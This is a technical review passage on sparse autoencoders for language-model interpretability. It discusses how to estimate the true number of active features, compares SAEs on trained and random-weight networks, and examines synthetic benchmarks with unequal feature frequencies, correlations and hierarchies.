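Lee and colleagues recommend a weight of 1/32, which gives an L0 of more than 2,000 in a space of 768 dimensions. The nearly perfect reconstruction is weak support for this L0, because an SAE with more active latents than dimensions can reconstruct almost anything without relying on sparsity. In layer 6, the error of an ordinary TopK SAE fell about fiftyfold when its active latents increased from 512 to 1,024. *ClasSAE* (2026) also reports a high L0 of 1,184 for top-AFA, in a comparison where the other SAEs had a target of about 380.

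*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs. Among the penalty strengths that don't worsen reconstruction, it chooses the one whose latents score highest on average for representing a single concept. This setting is useful for people who want to read the latents, but its L0 would match the true L0 only if the model's own features also scored highest.

### When a sparse description is unique

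The theory of sparse coding asks a related question: if an activation is a sum of $k$ directions from a known dictionary, could some other set of $k$ directions produce the same activation? A theorem of Donoho and Elad from 2003 rules this out when

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two directions.

If two different sets of $k$ directions gave the same activation, subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. The other directions in that combination would have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it, so there must be at least $1/\mu$ of them. The combination therefore needs at least $1 + 1/\mu$ directions, but $2k$ is smaller than that, so two such sets can't exist.

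With an overlap of 0.15, the limit is 3.8, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness for at most three active features. A better dictionary would raise the limit, but not by enough. In a dictionary of the size that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for Gemma, with 32,768 directions in 2,304 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.020, so the guarantee can never cover more than 25 active features.

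Three is a worst-case limit, and the limit for typical dictionaries is much higher. If the directions are random, any 2,304 of them are almost certain to be linearly independent, so an exact combination of up to 1,152 would be unique. This higher limit assumes no noise, and finding the combination could still be impractical. An L0 of 200 lies between the two limits, so we can't determine from them whether the description is unique. Both limits also assume that the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it.

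An SAE can fail to learn the dictionary even at the correct L0. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 equally frequent features with random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When the features had very unequal frequencies, even the TopK SAE recovered only 43%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs recovered the features perfectly at the correct L0, but the features in their data were perpendicular or nearly so.

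### Networks with random weights

Looking for a true L0 makes sense only if the activations have a sparse structure. Accurate reconstructions and interpretable latents seem to be evidence of that structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these results depend on anything the network has learned. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

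The random copies resembled the trained models much more than the control, both in reconstruction and in how well a language model could explain the latents. The gap in interpretability was smaller for larger models. L0 was 32 throughout, so the experiment compares the quality of the sparse descriptions but cannot measure how sparse the activations themselves are.

Latents from the random networks mostly fired on one token or a few at every depth, while those from the trained models became less token-specific in later layers. A random network still turns each token into a consistent vector, and each position holds only one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. An SAE could therefore describe much of the activation by identifying the token. That sparsity would be real, but it would come from the text and be little evidence of how many learned features are active.

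Random networks may also make dense data look sparse. Heap and colleagues passed artificial inputs through a small random network and trained SAEs on the outputs. Some inputs were sums of a few features, and others were Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. SAEs described the sparse inputs much more compactly than the noise, but this difference nearly disappeared in the outputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of text or create sparsity of their own. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and cite chess research in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

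### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE. A JumpReLU SAE with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 explained 85% of the variance in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and 58% when its decoder directions were fixed at random values. Part of that 58% comes from the size of the dictionary. An SAE that kept the 160 best matches among 73,728 random directions could, by a rough calculation, explain about 40% of the variance of Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions, even though the noise has no sparse structure. The share of variance explained therefore means little without such a comparison. Still, the gap between 58% and 85% shows that learned directions matter.

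In probing tests at an L0 of 225, single latents from a BatchTopK SAE with a random decoder identified labelled concepts with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. This makes the match between the elbow and the probing peak weaker evidence for a true L0, because good probing results evidently don't require correct decoder directions. However, the two studies used different probing tasks. A direct test would be to vary the L0 of SAEs with random decoders. Their $c_{\text{dec}}$ could not change, so if their probing performance also peaked near 200, less mixing in the decoder could not be the cause.

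Some measures do distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for CLIP, an image and text model, with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores for how well latents matched human-labelled concepts were much lower for both baselines, but one existing measure was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Matching latents to labelled concepts at a range of L0 values would therefore be a better test than most, though it covers only concepts that people have labelled.

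### Sparse data with a dense code

An SAE can also describe sparse data densely, as in the synthetic experiments of *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. Alexis Plascencia gave 256 features random directions in 64 dimensions. Most features fired on about 3% of inputs, and some were nested. Plascencia varied the penalty, the amount of nesting and the number of latents to map when SAEs recover the features and when they merge nested ones. The SAEs recovered very few features and never merged a pair by the study's definition.

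With half the pairs nested, about six features were active on an average input. SAEs with 256 latents activated between 75 and 122 of them, more than the number of dimensions, and the strongest penalty gave the densest code. An L1 penalty acts on total strength, so it can leave many latents faintly active, and the study counted any activation above $10^{-8}$. A higher cutoff would give a lower L0, but the SAEs also learned the wrong directions. For a typical feature, the best-matching latent had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for a random dictionary.

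Training some of the SAEs for twice as long made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common procedure, also produced no full recoveries and no merges, although a third of them had too few latents to recover everything. All were basic ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and used one set of feature directions, so other kinds may do better.

The study was not designed to estimate L0, but someone who saw only the SAEs' accurate reconstructions and high L0 would conclude that the data was dense. So a dense code is no more reliable evidence against sparse features than a sparse code is for them.

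### What a true L0 could mean

The true L0 is well defined in synthetic data because researchers generate each input from a list of features. In a real model, it depends on what one counts as a feature. A point on a circle can be described by one active latent out of 100 or by two out of four, and neither count is truer unless the model uses only one of these descriptions.

Absorption creates the same ambiguity. In the earlier parent and child example, both dictionaries reconstructed the data exactly, but the average L0 was 0.30 with separate latents and 0.25 with absorbing ones. The true L0 is 0.30 only if the two perpendicular directions are the right units. Because the activations fit both dictionaries, deciding this requires evidence about how the model uses the directions, such as results from interventions.

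The average number of active features also depends on how many features are counted. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data, the best L0 was 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. For a language model, the effect of adding rarer features depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. If the $i$th most common feature fires on a fraction $0.4/i$ of tokens, going from 16,384 features to a thousand times as many raises the average number active from 4.1 to 6.9. If the fraction is $0.4/\sqrt{i}$, the average rises from 102 to about 3,200. An SAE that misses most rare features could give a fair estimate of the total only in the first case.

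An average also hides differences across tokens and across texts, so two models with the same true L0 could have quite different amounts of interference on their densest tokens, where interference does the most harm.

The elbow near 200 is best read as an estimate of the fewest latents per token, on average, that a dictionary of 32,768 can use without distorting the directions. This is narrower than a count of the model's active features, but still useful. Further experiments could test it. If the elbow moved steadily as the dictionary grew, it would mostly reflect the SAE's width. If it also appeared near 200 in a copy of the model with random weights, it would reflect the text or the method more than anything the model had learned.

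## What happens when toy data is made more realistic

Researchers add correlations to synthetic data, where they know every feature, because they cannot remove the correlations from natural text to see how a language model changes. In some experiments, they train a small network on the synthetic data and examine how it arranges the features. In others, they use no network. They add up features along fixed directions and test whether an SAE can find them. The two kinds of experiment answer different questions, because data that is hard for an SAE may not be hard for the network.

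### Unequal frequencies

Shi and colleagues' calculation for two on/off features that share a dimension extends to features with unequal frequencies. If the common feature fires with probability $p$ and the rarer one with probability $q$, the expected error is $2pq$ when they share the dimension and $q$ when the dimension represents only the common feature. Sharing is therefore better when $p < 1/2$, regardless of $q$.

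The expected error also depends on which features share a dimension. If four features fire on 40%, 20%, 2% and 1% of inputs and share two dimensions, pairing the two common features gives an expected error of 0.16. Pairing the 40% feature with the 1% feature, and the 20% feature with the 2% feature, reduces it to 0.016.

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, trained the ReLU toy model on features with unequal sparsity. With two dimensions, the network can represent five equally sparse features, but when their sparsity was unequal it usually represented three and at most four. With 80 features in 20 dimensions, it represented roughly 57 when sparsity was equal and between 25 and 44 when it was unequal, as estimated by summing the squared lengths of all the feature directions.

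Both importance and frequency affected which features the network represented. When the most important features were also the most common, they had their own dimensions. When the most important features were the rarest, all the represented features shared dimensions. When all features were equally important, the network did not represent the most common ones.

That last result surprised Jain. Two readers of the post suggested complementary explanations, that common features take up the most room and that the bias can supply the average value of a feature the network ignores. The remaining error is the feature's variance, which is $p/3 - p^2/4$ for the toy model's uniform strengths. Ignoring a feature that is always active therefore adds no more error than ignoring one that is active on a third of inputs. This would account for the result if the omitted features were active on most inputs.

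Jain's experiment is small, and it is unclear whether the average density was the same in every case. If it varied, the inequality itself may not have caused the lower counts.

### Words as features

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took both feature frequencies and correlations from real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding prepositions and other very common function words. Each sample represents a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs as a bag of words, which ignores word order and records a 1 for each of the 10,000 words that occurs in the passage and a 0 for each that doesn't. They trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on 1.6 million of these samples.

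To rebuild feature $i$, the network computes

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and the sum is the interference. If $w_i$ has length 1, the first term is already correct and any interference is an error. But the direction can also be shorter, with interference making up the difference. Suppose two words always occur together, and the network gives both the same direction with a length of 0.71. When they are present, each contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's, so a single dimension rebuilds both exactly. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

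If the features vary together in only $m$ independent ways, a linear network with $m$ dimensions can reconstruct all of them, however many there are. Real text fits this description only approximately, so some interference is still error, which the ReLU and a negative bias can partly filter out.

Constructive interference also requires smaller weights. Representing each feature with a direction of length 1 gives a total squared length equal to the number of features, whereas the linear solution's total is only $m$, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the linear solution's total is a tenth as large. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours constructive interference.

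The number of dimensions in the network also affects how it arranges features. On 12 synthetic features whose correlations formed a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions used opposite pairs, one of the arrangements in the original toy model, and with 12 dimensions each feature got its own. In the text data, words clustered by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay.

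The months formed a circle in calendar order because January appears more often with December and February than with August. This could explain the circles of days and months that Engels and colleagues found in language models. But correlated inputs aren't the only possible cause of a circle. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and to give the relative positions of US cities. The inputs in these tasks were uncorrelated, but the networks still learned circles and a map because the tasks required those quantities.

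The clearest evidence of constructive interference comes from words related to the Beatles. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames. When one of these words was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. In similar passages without the word, the ReLU and the bias suppressed the false signal. The network therefore partly predicts the word from its context and tends to miss it when the context is unusual.

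The number of words that benefit from constructive interference is harder to determine. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder, and about 5,400 were in neither group. The 522 words do not all have to rely on constructive interference, since that many could fit in 800 dimensions with little overlap.

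As the number of dimensions grew, common words generally became perpendicular to one another before rarer ones did. The months, for example, did so before the Roman numerals. Ignoring a feature that is on with probability $p$ and off otherwise produces an error of $p(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ up to one half. Most of these words probably occur in fewer than half of the passages, so ignoring a more common word would produce more error. The order therefore need not contradict Jain's result, which is for equally important features.

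### What changes when features are correlated

As in the older account, the network needs a nonlinearity to remove false signals, uses opposite pairs in some conditions, and gives features separate dimensions when it has enough dimensions. But three of that account's conclusions hold only for uncorrelated features: that interference is always harmful, that a good arrangement keeps overlaps small, and that a linear network can't represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had tested correlated pairs, but their data varied substantially in every direction, so a linear solution could not separate the members of a pair.

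Correlations also weaken the link between the number of active features and the width a layer needs. When Prieto and colleagues used longer passages, more words were active per sample, but fewer principal components captured 95% of the variance. Having many active features (a high L0) is therefore less of a problem if they tend to occur together and the network arranges them accordingly.

Meaningful geometry is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature can sit among related features in activation space even when the network barely represents it. Words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still clustered by meaning.

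Each 20-paragraph sample contains far more related words than a single token in a language model has features for, so the experiment may overstate how much constructive interference is available on each token.

### A larger benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* reverses this trade-off. Its frequencies and correlations are invented, but it has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small. It generates each sample in five steps:

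1. Draw a Gaussian number for every feature. The numbers are slightly correlated because they share 25 random factors.
2. Let feature $i$ fire if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution, so the feature fires with probability $p_i$ whatever the correlations are.
3. Switch off every child whose parent is inactive. If several siblings are active, keep one at random.
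4. Give each active feature a strength from a Gaussian distribution, with negative values set to zero. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.
5. Multiply each strength by the feature's direction, add up the results, and add a constant bias.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 are outside the hierarchy. Steps like the third make children rarer, so the benchmark raises the children's initial probabilities to compensate.

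Firing probabilities follow a Zipf curve with an exponent of 0.5, rescaled to run from 40% down to 0.05%. That exponent is lower than any fitted to SAE latents. The mean L0 is 34, compared with 102 in the earlier example with the same exponent and maximum. Even the rarest feature fires about once in 2,000 samples, so the data has no equivalent of a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens.

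Feature strengths also vary less than in real models. The average strength is between 4 and 5, and the standard deviation is typically about a tenth of that, so the features are almost on/off. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the strongest latent accounted for about half of the total strength on a token.

The feature directions are random, apart from a short optimization that reduces their overlaps. With 34 equally strong features active, the interference would be about 0.21 of a feature's strength, compared with 0.29 for 200 active features in Gemma 2 2B. If that estimate of 200 is right, the benchmark is somewhat easier than the real model in this respect.

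### How well SAEs recover the features

The researchers trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents, reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. Three quarters of the features therefore can't have their own latent. The researchers used two scores to measure how well the SAEs recovered the features. The first is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and features, paired one to one. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector for its closest feature.

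Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed it best but recovered the features badly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs came between the two and performed about equally well. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the features are still easy to read from the activations, and most of the remaining error comes from the SAEs.

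Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on the same benchmark with their own training settings and got a different ranking. Their recovery score is the average highest cosine similarity between true features and learned directions.

| SAE | Variance explained, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Variance explained, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
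| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs rank last here but ranked first in the original study. The two studies used different scores and different values of L0, but a reversal this large suggests that training settings matter as much as the type of SAE. Neither ranking should count as a general result about these architectures.

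### Changing one property at a time

The largest differences in *SynthSAEBench* came from changing the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the features and their firing rates constant. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more, and every type of SAE except matching pursuit reconstructed the data less well. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed it better, but their recovery scores fell.

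In a small space, at least one of 4,096 directions will fit almost any remainder fairly well, so matching pursuit can reduce the error at every step. By a rough calculation, 25 steps with random directions would explain about half the variance of pure noise in 256 dimensions, but less than a fifth in 1,536 dimensions. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require the right features. This makes it more likely that Costa and colleagues' matching-pursuit results on real activations came from the encoder rather than from a hierarchy in the activations.

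Every type of SAE also detected features less accurately as the standard deviation of firing strengths rose from 0.5 to 10, because weak firings look like interference. The feature directions, however, became easier to learn. The test is partly unfair at the upper end, since about a third of firings there have a strength of exactly zero but the benchmark still counts them as firings.

Stronger correlations improved reconstruction and slightly reduced F1. Changing the number of shared factors made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that interference and the hierarchy outweigh the effect of correlation, but they tested only weak correlations. At the default setting, the Gaussian numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, compared with 0.40 in the earlier parent-and-child example. A rule that keeps the correlation matrix valid stops the typical correlation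 from rising much above 0.08 at any setting.

The hierarchy may well do more harm than this, but the published comparisons can't show how much because the researchers didn't report a version without trees. They did try deeper trees, which left the ranking of SAEs unchanged.

### Checking SAE tests against known features

Researchers usually have to use indirect tests to compare SAEs for language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the synthetic data to check whether SAEs that recover the features better score higher on these tests. The 35 SAEs in the study had recovery scores (average cosine similarity) ranging from 0.56 to 0.79.

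Sparse probing, which tries to identify a concept from a few latents, tracked recovery reasonably well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that involved features the SAE was expected to cover. But with 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so the test hardly separated good SAEs from mediocre ones.

Two tests that remove latents did worse. The first measures whether removing the latents for a misleading attribute corrects a biased classifier. At its standard setting, which removes ten latents, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, its correlation with recovery was −0.64. The second measures whether removing latents for one class leaves related classes intact. Its correlation with recovery was about zero at the standard setting.

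Some of these results depended on how often features fired. For features that the SAE was not expected to cover, sparse-probing scores should have little to do with recovery. The correlation between the two was 0.13 when Chanin halved all the firing rates and 0.23 at the normal rates, but 0.73 when the rates were 1.5 times as high. Chanin attributes this to frequent features becoming detectable through correlated latents. Each modified dataset had only five trained SAEs, so these numbers are imprecise. Still, how to interpret a probing score may depend on feature densities, which nobody knows for a real model.

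Sparse probing also doesn't test the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, its probing accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.857. This helps explain how SAEs with random decoders could do well on such tests.

### Longer tails

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied unequal frequencies without correlations or a hierarchy. Its data had between 3,072 and 12,288 features with random directions in 768 dimensions. Features fired independently, with an average of 60 per sample, and Zipf exponents ranged from 0 (equal frequencies) to 1. Unlike in the previous benchmark, each SAE had as many latents as there were features.

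The table shows how well two types of SAE recovered the feature directions, measured by average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. Random directions would score about 0.10 to 0.15.

| Zipf exponent | ReLU, 3,072 features | ReLU, 12,288 features | TopK, 3,072 features | TopK, 12,288 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
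| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

With 3,072 features, a longer tail made recovery worse, especially for ReLU SAEs. But TopK SAEs with 12,288 features recovered more as the tail grew longer. This is probably because they learned almost nothing when all features were equally frequent, while an unequal distribution has some common features that are easier to learn.

The rows with an exponent of 1 include very common features as well as rare ones, because such a steep curve can keep about 60 features active only if the most common ones fire constantly. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, the top six features fire on every input, and roughly 60 fire on more than 10% of inputs. The ReLU SAEs with this exponent reconstructed the data worse than a constant prediction, which suggests that training failed, and dense features could have contributed to that as much as rare ones.

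Choi and colleagues' own method recovered the features nearly perfectly in all 16 settings, so the long tail had not removed the information needed to find them. Like Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, the method solves an optimization problem for every input. It then re-estimates the strengths without the sparsity penalty and discourages similar directions from being active together. Better encoding alone did not make up for poorly learned directions, though. When the researchers kept a TopK SAE's directions and optimized only the strengths, recovery of the strengths improved from 0.86 to 0.95 with 3,072 equally frequent features, but stayed at 0.02 with 12,288.

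These results seem to conflict with the failure of matching pursuit, which also encodes each input in several steps. But matching pursuit adds latents one at a time, while Choi and colleagues adjust all of them together. Their data was also easier because every feature could have its own latent. Running their method on *SynthSAEBench* would show which difference matters.

### What invented statistics can show

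*SynthSAEBench* describes its benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test". The data is built from features that add up along fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is reasonable, but a failure counts against a type of SAE only if better training settings would not have prevented it, and the reversed rankings show that settings matter a lot. Success is weaker evidence about how an SAE would perform on a real model, because the data has no feature manifolds and no features that persist from one sample to the next.

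The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs for language models, such as good probing scores for Matryoshka SAEs despite poor reconstruction. This is weak evidence that its statistics are realistic, because the main pattern barely changed with different correlations, firing rates, strengths and tree depths, and would probably have appeared even with quite different statistics.

So far, unequal feature frequencies seem to be the departure from the toy model that harms SAEs most. With 3,072 features, they cut the recovery score of ReLU SAEs from 0.98 to 0.33, though the score of TopK SAEs fell only to 0.76. Highly variable feature strengths also did clear harm, while weak correlations did little. Strong correlations and the hierarchy can't be ranked against these. Putting more features in the same space harmed TopK SAEs more than any of these frequency changes did, but that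 increases superposition rather than breaking an assumption.

This ranking applies to SAEs and may not hold for networks. Correlations that lead an SAE to mix features can help a network represent more features, as in the bag-of-words experiments. Training on correlated data also gives a network feature directions that suit the correlations, whereas the larger benchmarks assign directions at random. Prieto and colleagues propose testing SAEs on their autoencoders, which would combine known features, word frequencies and correlations from real text, and directions learned by a network.
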